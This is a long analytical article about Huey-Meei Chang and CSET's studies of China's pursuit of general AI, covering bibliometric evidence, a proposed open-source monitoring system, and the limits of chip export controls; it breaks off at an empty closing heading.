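# Huey-Meei Chang on what China's pursuit of general AI means for AI safety and governance

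## Who Huey-Meei Chang is and what her studies found, 2020 to 2023

Huey-Meei Chang studies Chinese science and technology at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research organisation that examines how new technologies affect security. Since 2020, she and her colleagues have used Chinese-language sources to argue that China is trying to build general AI, artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones, on its own. Most AI systems of the 2010s did a single job, such as recognising faces or playing Go. A general system could do research, make plans or design better AI, so governments and safety researchers care who is building one and how far along they are.

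Western debate about the Chinese effort has mostly concerned large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the chips used to train them. Chang and her co-authors think this covers only part of what China is doing. They want the United States to monitor the rest through public sources and to talk with the scientists involved. They base these recommendations largely on evidence they collected between 2020 and 2023, which shows much more clearly what Chinese researchers want than how far they have got.

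Chang earned a degree in mathematical statistics at National Taipei University and began her career as a data analyst at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, according to her staff profile, CSET's *Huey-Meei Chang*. After emigrating to the United States, she taught Chinese-language document analysis at government agencies for twelve years, then joined CSET in 2019, the year it opened. Her constant co-author is William Hannas, formerly the Central Intelligence Agency's senior expert for China open-source analysis, which draws on published material. For a 2023 CSET study of Chinese research papers, they worked with Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown, and Daniel Chou, a data scientist. Chang has rarely published or spoken alone on the subject, so most of the views below are the group's.

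### General AI and its Chinese name

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng) literally means "general artificial intelligence". English speakers more often say "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and usually mean a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) rejected the term AGI because they thought it made the human mind the standard, including its consciousness, emotion and morality. They also thought that an analyst looking for a humanlike machine might overlook a powerful one of another kind. They preferred the Chinese word order and defined their target as broadly capable AI that functions autonomously in novel circumstances, whether it falls short of human ability or exceeds it. A CSET translator later took the same position in a note to Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial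 Intelligence*, arguing that Chinese writers who use the phrase usually mean broad capability rather than humanlike cognition.

Chang and Hannas have since changed their position. In July 2024, Mercy Kuo interviewed Chang without Hannas for the magazine The Diplomat. In the interview, published as *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI* (Kuo, 2024), Chang described general AI as roughly human-level or better. In a later interview with Kuo, she and Hannas said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. The Chinese term's origin supports this, since Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised "AGI", proposed it as a name for the same concept.

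This matters because much of the evidence consists of Chinese institutions declaring that they work on 通用人工智能. If they mean only broad capability, they are claiming much less than work on a human-level machine. Usage probably varies with the speaker. Huang Tiejun, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, openly advocates superintelligence, while developers at the games company Tencent called a game-playing program "a seed" of general AI.

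### The 2017 plan

The group's argument that China's pursuit of general AI is a coordinated national effort starts from the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's State Council issued in July 2017. The plan aims to keep pace with the world's advanced levels by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and reach world-leading levels in theory, technology and applications by 2030. One purpose given in its opening sentence is "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

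In business, a first mover gets a head start that rivals may or may not close. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, take the phrase to mean something more drastic, in which a country uses its early AI to make better AI, and so on, until nobody else can compete. Chang told Kuo in 2024 that a first-mover advantage in AI "might be irreversible". The idea of an irreversible lead is an inference from how AI might develop. The sentence in the plan mentions the phrase alongside the aim of becoming a global power in science and technology, and does not describe a runaway lead.

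The plan's objectives for 2030 call for breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, but they do not mention general AI either. Chang and her co-authors nevertheless wrote in the 2023 CSET study that the plan announced China's intent to build general AI and treated brain-inspired research as a path to it. Better evidence of official interest came in April 2023, when the Politburo, meeting under Xi Jinping, called for attention to developing general AI, using the term 通用人工智能.

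### Three routes

In 2022 the group sorted Chinese work into three routes to general AI. The first is mainstream machine learning, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data. This route includes language models and receives most of the funding, in China as elsewhere.

Brain-inspired AI borrows, closely or very loosely, from the structure or workings of biological brains. In *China AI-Brain Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) called it "strong" when researchers describe mathematically what neurons do and run those descriptions on a computer, and "weak" when researchers reproduce a skill such as associative recall without requiring the algorithm to resemble anything in the brain. Connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, supplies the data for the strong form.

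The last route runs through brain-computer interfaces, devices that link brain signals directly to a computer. The group includes this route, though the product is not obviously an AI, because it reasons that a person with a fast enough link to computing resources would form a more capable system than either alone. Some Chinese developers describe a similar goal. NeuraMatrix, a start-up that came out of Tsinghua University in 2019, states that it aims to augment healthy people by merging human and artificial intelligence. But when the team searched for Chinese papers on these interfaces, it found 4,078, only a few of which focused specifically on general AI. It set most of them aside for a separate study, which Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024) published as *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*.

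### The first evidence: keywords, a survey and a list

For the 2020 study, the team searched CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic journals, for Chinese-language articles on brain-inspired AI from 2010 to 2019, and ended up with 561. The yearly count rose from 8 in 2010 to 102 in 2016, when the state began promoting the field, and 112 in 2019. The team then extracted 2,191 keywords and assigned each one by hand, where possible, to one of ten areas that mark serious work in the field, such as planning, episodic memory or continual learning (picking up new tasks without forgetting old ones). Of the 561 papers, 352 matched at least one area, though a keyword match shows only that a paper addressed a problem, not how well it did so.

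The same study included a survey in which 74 percent of the Chinese researchers who answered thought that brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI, defined in the question as human-equivalent intelligence or better. That result has been repeated more widely than it should be, since it represents only about 36 people. The team wrote to nearly 850 people and received 49 complete replies, a response rate of 5.8 percent, partly because the survey coincided with the Spring Festival and the outbreak of COVID-19. Of the 49, 24 were specialists in brain-inspired AI, and 83 percent of them expected their field to lead to AGI, compared with 64 percent of the generalists. Among those who expected AGI at all, 63 percent thought it was more than ten years away. The survey is decent evidence that some working scientists in China believe brain-inspired AI will lead to AGI, but it gives little indication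 of how common that belief is.

Hannas and colleagues concluded that the programme was genuine but found no sign that a breakthrough was imminent. Their expert reviewer, the computational neuroscientist Jennifer Wang, wrote that many provincial institutes had gladly taken the extra money in 2016 and continued the research they were already doing. The committed scientists, she wrote, were a smaller group, mostly around the new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai.

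The 2022 study described ten institutions for each of the three routes, 29 in total, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) appears under two. The team chose them for their professional standing, accomplishments, published research and declarations of intent that it judged reliable. Several appear to be serious about general AI. The telecommunications company Huawei had a five-year investment plan that assumed general AI by 2030. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed body founded in 2020, planned to have a thousand researchers. Its director, Zhu Songchun, had run a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years.

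Other entries have less to do with general AI. Bohai University is listed mainly because one advocate of general AI teaches in its College of Education Science, and the centre at Shanghai's Ruijin Hospital was founded to treat depression and similar illnesses with brain implants. The list is useful as a guide to where to look, which is how Hannas and colleagues presented it when they called it a "seed list", but its 29 entries are not equally serious projects.

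### The 850 papers

In 2023 the team set out to check these declarations against published research. It listed a dozen topics it considered bottlenecks on the way to general AI, including memory, reasoning, learning from few examples and embodiment (learning through a body that acts in the world, the subject of one of the group's 2025 reports). It then searched Chinese and English sources for papers from 2018 to 2022 by scientists with Chinese affiliations.

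The team scored the papers from its first searches, giving two points for a favourable expert review and one each for journal rank, funding body, citations and downloads. When a paper scored three points or more, the team also searched for other work by its authors, which brought the total to 506. It then searched for papers by leading scientists from CSET's earlier reports, and searched by funding code and through institute websites and English-language journals and conferences. The team pruned the results over several rounds, removing thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, facial recognition and other routine applications, and 850 papers remained.

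The team found papers on all twelve topics, and another 61 that discussed general AI without tackling a specific problem. The corpus has more than 2,000 authors. The team recorded 1,760 Chinese names from the bylines, and 245 of those names appear on two or more papers and 32 on five or more. This fits the group's conclusion that interest is spread over a broad talent base, but it does not mean that 2,000 people are working towards general AI, because the count includes people who co-wrote a single paper on a topic such as visual attention.

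The 2023 study used a looser filter than its predecessor, which limits what can be concluded from its corpus. The team included machine-learning papers that aimed at a cognitive ability, even if they drew nothing from neuroscience. This is reasonable for a study of general AI, but it admits a lot of work that any large computer science department would produce. It also means that the increase from 352 papers to 850 cannot be read as growth in the research itself. The team made no comparison with another country, and the same search on American, British or Japanese papers would very likely find work on all twelve topics too.

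Some of the apparent confirmation is also circular. Of 20 organisations singled out in the 2022 study, 17 appear in the corpus, with an average of 25.2 papers against 3.9 for Chinese institutions overall. The team took this as support for its earlier choices, but it had used scientists from those earlier reports to find papers.

The study's best-known figure is its count of 587 papers, "or 70 percent" of the corpus, from five Beijing institutions. The 587 is the sum of their totals: Peking University 153, CASIA 152, Tsinghua University 139, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences 104 and BIGAI 39. Since the team recorded several authors per paper and up to two Chinese affiliations per author, a paper by one author at BIGAI and another at Peking University counts toward both totals and so twice in the 587. Across the whole corpus, 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each,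 or about 1,440 in total, but there were only 850 papers, so many were counted for more than one institution.

Many papers are probably counted for more than one of these five institutions. BIGAI works closely with Peking and Tsinghua, and CASIA's director is also dean of the AI school at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If every paper from that university also had a CASIA author, and every BIGAI paper had an author at Peking or Tsinghua, the share would be at most 52 percent. The published totals do not allow an exact figure, so 70 percent is only the maximum. Beijing still leads, since no institution outside the capital has more than 61 papers. CASIA's total may also be higher partly because the sources included two journals that CASIA publishes.

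CSET's team acknowledged other weaknesses. It offered its data for inspection, but its decisions on which papers to include rested on expert opinion "that cannot be reproduced externally". Secret work would be missing, because states do not publish their strategic research. The team also could not get the full text of Chinese theses and dissertations, which, judging by their titles, may contain a higher proportion of relevant work than the journals do. The missing secret work and theses would make the corpus understate the Chinese effort. The loose filter would make it overstate that effort, at least as a count of deliberate work on general AI, and nobody can say which effect is larger.

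The three studies show that prominent Chinese scientists say they want general AI, that state bodies fund them, and that researchers at many institutions publish on the problems that stand in the way. The studies do not measure progress, because counting papers on continual learning does not show whether anyone's system learns continually. They also give no figure for spending. The 2020 team tried to estimate what the National Natural Science Foundation, the main source of individual grants, spent on brain-related AI, but gave up because the foundation published too little about its larger projects.

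The corpus does not show how China stands relative to the United States, and the team said that such a comparison was not among its goals. In 2024, however, Chang told Kuo that the race to lead in AI was "a draw with the momentum in China's favor", with China ahead on talent, the United States ahead on chips, and the two about even on data.

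## Monitoring China's AI as a safety measure: the proposals of 2022 and 2023

Lists of institutions and counts of papers go out of date quickly, so in their 2022 study Chang and her co-authors proposed a permanent "watchboard", a system that checks public sources against a list of warning signs and alerts analysts when one appears. Governments already had such lists for nuclear and other weapons. The team found none for general AI, partly because nobody agrees on what it will look like.

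### Why watch China

Hannas and colleagues gave ten reasons for building the watchboard. They first conceded that many countries, including the United States, could build AI that poses catastrophic risks, and that they thought China no more likely than half a dozen other states to use such AI to harm America.

Four of their reasons concern safety. Even a small chance of China, or anyone else, stumbling into runaway AI would justify close attention, because the results could be so grave. The team thought China was unlikely to admit foreign inspectors, and feared that it would be slow to report an accident, as it had been with COVID-19. Accurate information would also keep Americans from exaggerating the threat and starting a needless arms race, and it would reveal ways to cooperate on AI safety and on problems such as climate change.

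Most of the other reasons are about competition. China wants to lead the world in AI, might export AI for political repression, and acquires technology abroad. A watchboard could detect unwelcome technology transfers, which the team wanted to report to the authorities for legal action, and could give American companies early news of Chinese research. The most candid reason is that China-related topics attract the most attention in Washington, and so the most money, which makes China the best place to start a system that should eventually cover every country.

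China also runs a much larger operation of the same kind, which it calls science and technology intelligence. In *China's STI Operations* (2021), a CSET study, Hannas and Chang traced it to statutes of 1958, put its staff at some 100,000, and credited it with helping China develop nuclear weapons. CSET has also published a lower staff figure, of more than 60,000, in a proposal for an American counterpart, so neither number is precise. Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues also proposed that counterpart in *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*. It would have covered all of foreign science, while the watchboard was a smaller version that one institution could start by itself.

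### COVID-19 and the missile gap

The COVID-19 argument rests on the Chinese government's slow response to requests for information, and the record supports it. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. A Shanghai laboratory released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 without official permission, and the authorities closed the laboratory the next day. The government may well delay news of an AI accident too.

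The same episode supports open-source monitoring better than the team's own argument does. On 30 December 2019 ProMED, a disease-alert network, circulated a warning about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, based on reports from the Chinese internet. Wuhan's health commission made its first public statement the next day. But an epidemic is hard to hide because it fills hospitals, and patients and doctors talk. A dangerous AI system in a company's data centre might leave no public trace until it acted outside it. A watchboard could show who was in a position to have an accident, but probably not whether one had happened.

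The team's other analogy is the "missile gap", the belief among many American politicians in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. In 2022 the team used the episode to warn against overreaction. In its 2023 study of Chinese research papers, CSET used it to warn that if a country hides its science, for instance by restricting access to its journals, its rivals may assume the worst and turn to spying, which drives more research underground.

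This history shows that the danger is real, but it gives much weaker support to the proposed remedy. Public sources helped create the scare, because Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, and secret satellite photography ended it. An analyst who trusts Chinese institutes' declarations about general AI could make the same mistake. General AI also has nothing as easy to count as missile launchers. And better information did not stop the build-up, since the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

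The team added that such an overreaction had "nearly happened at least once already" in AI. The only source for this is a personal communication from Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, so readers cannot judge the claim.

### From database to alert

The system starts with a database of people and organisations. The team entered the institutions from the 2022 study, Chinese speakers at general-AI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors from Chinese journals. Analysts can then map who works with whom by location, co-authorship and citation.

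Much of the work goes into identifying authors from their names. An English-language journal may print Zhu Songchun as "Zhu, S.", which could refer to many people. In the 2023 study, the team could not find the Chinese characters for the names of 30 percent of first authors in English-language publications, even though Hannas had written a book on the problem.

The warning signs come in two lists. The general list includes new concentrations of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI), rising budgets, new buildings, suspicious government purchases, increased breeding of monkeys and other primates for research, and the "disappearance" of important researchers, which may mean their work has become secret. The other list covers research topics, such as brain implants, whole-brain emulation and the problem of controlling an advanced AI.

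Some of these signs are far too broad. "Hardware advances (in general)" would trigger an alert every week, and a researcher who stops publishing may have joined a company or retired. The lists have no thresholds or weights. The team said it was not yet trying to measure progress, only to find out who was taking which steps.

The team drew up a third list, of Chinese and English keywords, to search for the signs. It planned to keep the list to between 100 and 200 terms, including the names of selected scientists. The software periodically searches for these terms in the project's own database, in CSET's large collection of scholarly papers, and on the internet, including news feeds. It removes duplicates and alerts an analyst, who decides whether the result matters. The team also proposed surveying AI experts occasionally to decide which terms should count most.

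Some of the published Chinese terms would not have worked. For "embodiment", the list gives 体现, an everyday verb meaning "to reflect" or "to show". Chinese AI researchers use 具身, the central term in the group's own later report on embodied AI. For "architecture search", a method of designing neural networks automatically, the list gives 建筑搜索, which uses the word for building architecture. Searches on these terms would return mostly irrelevant results and miss the research they were meant to find. The team called the lists a first attempt and invited experts to improve them, and errors like these are easy to fix. But they show that someone has to test every keyword against known papers before an analyst can treat a lack of search results as reassuring.

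### Two trials: Xiamen and Wuhan

The team described two early trials, calling one a success and the other a failure. The successful trial concerned Xiamen University, where the researcher Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project until about 2010. In 2017 Seth Baum dropped the project from his inventory of general-AI projects worldwide. The team searched again in 2021.

Hannas and colleagues found a new AI institute with many tenure-track posts. One of its professors described solving "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old skills as a neural network learns new ones, as the key to general AI. Goertzel was a visiting professor at the university. Researchers there had written papers with organisations that Hannas and colleagues considered developers of general AI, including 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei and 16 with CASIA. They saw ample evidence that the university was moving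 back towards general AI. They had not found a "hot" research programme, but thought this was "likely a distinction without a difference".

That difference matters a great deal for a warning system. Machine vision, pattern recognition and joint papers with Tencent would fit almost any large Chinese AI department, and one item on the team's list was slides by a humanities dean and his colleagues on the definition of AGI. The team also named no result that would have counted against its hypothesis. The search gave reason to look more closely at Xiamen, as a first search should, but it did not establish that a programme existed.

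The team failed to recognise Wuhan's importance in AI until mid-2021, when it ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers they had published in Chinese journals. It was surprised to find Wuhan University's School of Information Management second for 2020, with 1,249 papers, and two other Wuhan universities in the top 20. The team then recalled two brain imaging grants to professors in Wuhan, of about $10.2 million and $2.8 million. It had set them aside as outliers because the average grant in its sample was under $120,000. It had also missed the opening of an AI computing centre in the city in May 2021 and an announcement that month by CASIA, Huawei and a local development zone that they would build a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform".

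Some of these signs look stronger in hindsight than they were. The School of Information Management had already ranked first in 2015, so its position in 2020 did not show a rise, and a large output of AI papers is weak evidence of work on general AI. The May announcement is much better evidence. It contained the phrase 通用人工智能, which is on the keyword list, so even a simple news alert would probably have caught it. Wuhan therefore supports the case for simple, routine searching more strongly than the claim that a watchboard could have forecast the city's rise. The team was still right to be interested in the city, because by 2025 Wuhan's programme was large enough to fill a report of its own.

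Hannas and colleagues asked for about eleven people to run the system properly. Six would be Chinese linguists who collect, check and analyse material. The others would be a database manager, a programmer, an editor, a project manager and someone to deal with outside experts. They thought no existing intelligence agency was suited to the job and preferred an unclassified setting, but offered their methods to any non-commercial American or allied organisation that would take it on. They gave no budget, but a team of eleven would cost so little by the standards of intelligence work that even modest findings would justify the expense.

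### The five recommendations of 2023

A year later, after sorting 850 papers largely by hand, the group concluded that it could not continue working this way. In 2023 CSET recommended, first, automating more of the work and finding an institutional sponsor for it, and second, creating a professional monitoring body, shared between the federal government, universities and policy institutes, to follow breakthrough technologies in all countries. In October of that year The Washington Times (2023) reported that Hannas had told a congressional hearing that American efforts to monitor foreign science were "frankly pathetic", and worse than useless because they gave the impression that somebody was doing the job.

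The third recommendation was to build contacts with Chinese scientists working on advanced AI. CSET pointed out that most of them had worked abroad or would, and wanted the government to record and encourage these links as a basis for talks on shared concerns, including AI safety. Current ties are thinner than this suggests, since only 66 of the 850 papers listed an American affiliation. The University of California, Los Angeles, where Zhu used to work, accounted for an outsized share of those links. But personal history may matter more than current affiliation for starting talks.

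CSET also wanted both countries to keep their research visible to each other. Besides preventing another missile gap, openness lets scientists everywhere check one another's work and expose fake scholarship. In its last recommendation, CSET warned that an unrestrained race would be risky, but so would American limits on general AI that other countries did not share, ethics rules that only one side followed, and unverifiable agreements based on trust.

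That leaves open what kind of agreement would be acceptable, a question that came up again with the slowdown proposals of 2026. Open-source monitoring cannot verify an agreement by itself, because it depends on what the other side chooses to publish, and a government that meant to cheat would publish less. A sudden drop in publications might raise suspicion, but it would not prove a violation. CSET admitted in the same recommendations that it had no solution to the existential dangers of general AI.

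Monitoring also conflicts with engagement. A Chinese scientist who knows that an American watchboard records foreign contacts and reports suspect ones to the authorities has good reason to avoid such contacts. The group wanted both monitoring and engagement but did not say how to keep them separate. One solution would be to have an organisation with no role in enforcement handle the safety contacts.

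The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, has also argued for scientific engagement over isolation, but it notes that China's own political controls and strict data rules make foreign researchers hesitant.

The group repeated its call for monitoring throughout 2025. Monitoring was one of only two recommendations in CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, published in January. In May, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) called the recommendation their "standing plea" in *Wuhan’s AI Development* and wrote that the United States and its allies still had no reliable way to track China's progress in AI. In December, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) added in *China’s Embodied AI* that allied countries should monitor China together, as a basis for engaging with it, and that someone should benchmark Chinese claims so that analysts would not be led "down blind alleys".

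### Three objections

The call for benchmarks partly addresses the most serious objection to the approach, that public documents show what people intend much better than what they can do. The group has become franker about this limitation. In the December report, Hannas and colleagues wrote that a few analysts reading open literature, with occasional goodwill visits, get only "a fractional view". They also said it was hard to tell how much Chinese work on embodied AI would advance general AI and how much would simply produce better robots.

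Monitoring might also intensify the race it is meant to calm. A watchboard that looks only at China for signs of progress towards general AI will mostly produce news of Chinese progress. Without the same search in other countries, readers cannot tell whether a new laboratory in Wuhan is alarming or ordinary. The 2022 study warned that too much caution could give China the first-mover advantage, which is the kind of argument people make for going faster. Ignorance would not necessarily be safer, since policymakers who know little about China can still be frightened by it. The simplest protection would be to report dead ends and failures as prominently as advances, and to routinely make the comparison with other countries that the December report requested.

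Monitoring also depends on access to Chinese sources, which China can close. In the spring of 2023 CNKI, the journal database on which the group relied, cut off many foreign subscribers from parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference papers. The 2022 team had foreseen that data might disappear once the monitoring became known. Publishing the list of indicators adds to this risk, because it shows Chinese institutions what to hide. But Chinese companies and local governments need publicity to attract investors and staff, and an announcement of that kind revealed the work in Wuhan.

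### What the United States had built by December 2026

American monitoring of Chinese AI grew in 2025 and 2026 through separate efforts. The clearest advance was in testing finished models, which provides direct evidence of capability that papers cannot. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they trailed American models in performance and security.

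Congress has since taken up the subject. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found that American businesses used these models widely, that much of this use was hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how the models behave. They recommended finding out where the models are running, sharing information about threats and working with allies. These steps would monitor Chinese products in America, whereas the watchboard was meant to follow research in China years before it became a product.

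Open-source intelligence has also gained support. Vance (2026) reports in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* that the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 in July 2026 that made AI and open-source intelligence priorities. A year earlier, in *America Needs a “China Tech Power Report”*, Kakutani (2025) of the conservative Heritage Foundation proposed that the government survey Chinese technology using open sources and declassified intelligence. Kakutani argued that American debate about China lacked agreed facts. Chang and her colleagues had made a similar argument in 2022.

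The official body closest to the group's idea is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created it in 2000, before any of the group's studies, to monitor how economic ties with China affect national security. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers many subjects, including the "AI tech stack", the layers of technology that AI systems need. The commission also looks beyond language models, and in August 2026 it reported that China's factories and industrial robots were supplying valuable data for embodied AI. But it publishes reports and does not run a continuous system of alerts.

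The commission's experience also shows how hard it is to combine monitoring with engagement. Its members visited China in July 2026, for the first time in seven years, and discussed AI among other topics. They plan to return at least once a year, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip*. But the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*, reported that the vice chair, Mike Kuiken, complained that they did not get many of the meetings they wanted. The site quoted Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, who said Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. The commission's recent reports had recommended closer scrutiny of Chinese technology, and Simon said Beijing saw risk and little strategic benefit in letting executives of leading technology companies speak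 frankly to the commission's members.

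## Alternative paths, computing power and export controls: the reports of 2025

The United States has tried to slow China's AI mainly by restricting chips. Its October 2022 export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Some of the people behind the controls came from Chang's centre, including Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In three 2025 reports, Chang and her co-authors described Chinese work that a policy focused on chips might miss.

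### January: doubts about language models

For its January report, CSET's team collected public statements by ten prominent Chinese scientists on whether language models could lead to general AI. Much like Western critics, the scientists complained that the models invent facts, reason poorly, consume too much data and power, and have no contact with the physical world. Zhu Songchun likened China's achievements in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

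The scientists disagreed about the remedy. Zhu held that enlarging existing models could not produce general AI. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, expected enlarging them to keep working for a long time but thought a human-level system would also have to be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun wanted to combine language models with brain-inspired and embodied AI. Zhu softened his position in March 2025, when he called his relationship with large models one of "symbiosis". He compared them to the human subconscious, on top of which he would build the machinery for thinking and deciding. Chang had expected something like this in 2024, when she told Kuo that the "small data" models of Zhu and Zeng Yi, a brain-inspired AI researcher at CASIA, might one day be joined to language models, and that general AI would then become a real possibility.

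To check the statements against research, the team searched for papers since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models. It found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 that addressed weaknesses of language models. These papers are weak evidence that China is looking for alternatives to language models. Judging by their titles, at least five of the 24 are attempts to improve language models, for example by fine-tuning them more cheaply. Three concern spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons exchange timed pulses as biological ones do, and one presents a chip that computes with light. As in 2023, the team did not compare China with another country.

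The team concluded that Western companies had created a "monoculture" and would have few alternatives if language models fell short. It thought China's broader, state-directed programme might succeed as its early investment in solar panels had, which led to China making at least 75 percent of the world's panels. It therefore recommended that the US government support approaches to general AI other than language models and monitor China's approaches.

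The team also made predictions about language models, some of which now look wrong. It wrote that there was "no theoretical basis" for expecting reasoning to emerge from training a model to predict the next word. It thought that OpenAI's o1, which works through problems in steps, still lacked a "reasoning engine", and that such systems might be good enough for cover letters and travel itineraries. Zhu's charge that language models lack mathematical reasoning is no longer tenable. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, up from a best score of about 5 percent when the tier was launched in July 2025.

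The criticism that models invent facts has held up better. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. But the firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 percent, so the fault does not seem to be inherent in the method, though the team had suggested it was.

A defender of the January report could answer that today's best systems are no longer pure language models. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and the team counted that method among the successes of brain-inspired AI. The point is fair, but it undermines the charge of monoculture, because it means American companies have been mixing approaches all along. FrontierMath also does not test two of the critics' other concerns, learning continually and coping with the physical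 world.

### May: Wuhan as a test bed

In May, Hannas and colleagues described an attempt to develop general AI by using it throughout a city, Wuhan. In 2021, CASIA and Huawei announced a platform to bring AI into the city's factories, laboratories and shops. A second project came from an institute that Peking University helped set up there in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. The developers believe that an AI dealing with real people and machines will learn things it could never learn from the internet. They expect that as it improves, it will become more useful to the city and so gain more experience.

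The second project's main product is a "large-scale social simulator", first released in October 2024. Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at BIGAI, described it as a virtual society of millions of people in a realistic 3D environment, where officials can try out a policy and observe its long-term effects. Zhu said it could help run very large cities and monitor the movement of their populations. He denied that it was a "city brain", the Chinese name for systems that manage a city with data from cameras and sensors, but Hannas and colleagues found the connection hard to ignore.

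The evidence for all this comes mostly from the developers and local newspapers. It shows that the institutes and computing centres exist, but not that the simulator has predicted anything correctly or that any AI has become more general by using it. Hannas and colleagues also wrote that a funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation confirmed state backing for the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations with many agents and does not mention Wuhan.

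### December: embodied AI as national policy

By the end of the year the reports covered much more than one city. Hannas and colleagues traced official support for embodied AI from a Beijing city notice of May 2023 to the premier's annual work report of March 2025, which included it for the first time, and a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that October. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for some 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion). A National Library of Standards guide grades embodied systems by stage of development, with AGI as the last stage.

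China has other reasons to want robots. The Carnegie Endowment's study of the policy (2025) named the slow economy and the ageing population among the problems that embodied AI might ease. It said that leadership in the field could put China ahead in the race to general AI, but only "in theory". Hannas and colleagues also conceded in their recommendations that "embodiment per se will not lead automatically to AGI", a point they credited to their colleague Max Riesenhuber.

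Much of the Chinese programme also builds on language models. In 2023 the industry ministry called for a robot "brain" based on large AI models, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming has said that a language model can serve as a robot's brain. Exceptions include a humanoid robot system from Chengdu that uses several small models on the robot itself for reasoning, without heavy cloud computing. But most of the embodied AI in the December report looks more like an extension of large models than an alternative to them.

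### The argument about computing power

Taken together, the reports support an argument about compute:

1. General AI may be reachable with much less compute than the largest language models need, or on hardware that the United States does not control.
2. Chinese institutions are seriously looking for such routes.
3. Chip controls slow only the work that needs the controlled chips, and counting chips or training runs reveals only the work that uses a lot of them.
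4. So these measures will neither stop nor reveal all of China's work on general AI.

Chang and her co-authors have come close to this conclusion but have not quite stated it. In January they called it "dangerously misleading" to treat the race as a contest for data, chips, talent and energy, because Chinese alternatives depend less on the size of models. In May they wrote that DeepSeek's success, which took less time and compute than expected, was a reminder that China might have other routes. But none of the three reports mentions chip export controls in its recommendations. CSET's reply to 2025 op-eds by Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan does not mention them in its recommendations either. The reply recommends that the United States pursue several approaches and back them with national resources.

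Chang made her clearest statement on the controls in her 2024 interview, where she said that they had "succeeded temporarily". She listed China's workarounds: using more chips of lower quality, buying through third parties, writing efficient algorithms, training models elsewhere, developing its own technology and, hypothetically, stealing. Most of these are ways to keep building language models under the controls rather than to do without such models.

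Others have drawn stronger conclusions. The Washington Times (2025), which interviewed Hannas but did not attribute the claim to him, wrote that export controls had forced Chinese researchers to consider different systems. The controls are doubtful as a main cause, since the state was promoting brain-inspired AI by 2016, BIGAI opened in 2020 and the Wuhan platform dates from 2021, all before the controls of October 2022. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues more plausibly that the controls gained time but also pushed Chinese companies to make progress with less hardware. A contributor to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* objected that export controls and compute thresholds (rules that apply once a training run passes a certain size) both assume that danger grows with size.

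The argument is sound but modest, because few people would claim that chip controls stop everything. Showing that the controls are not worth having would also require evidence that a low-compute route could produce general AI about as soon as language models do. The human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts, proves that such a route is possible in principle, but the three reports do not compare any of the Chinese alternatives with a leading language model. DeepSeek does not provide this evidence either, because it built language models on Nvidia chips. It showed that such models can be trained more efficiently, and a competitor with more chips can copy its methods to train a larger one.

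Hannas told The Washington Times that the alternatives might receive 30 to 40 percent of what the Chinese government spends on general AI. This estimate is little more than a guess, because he based it on the number of funding items in official documents, not the amounts.

### What Wuhan's computers show

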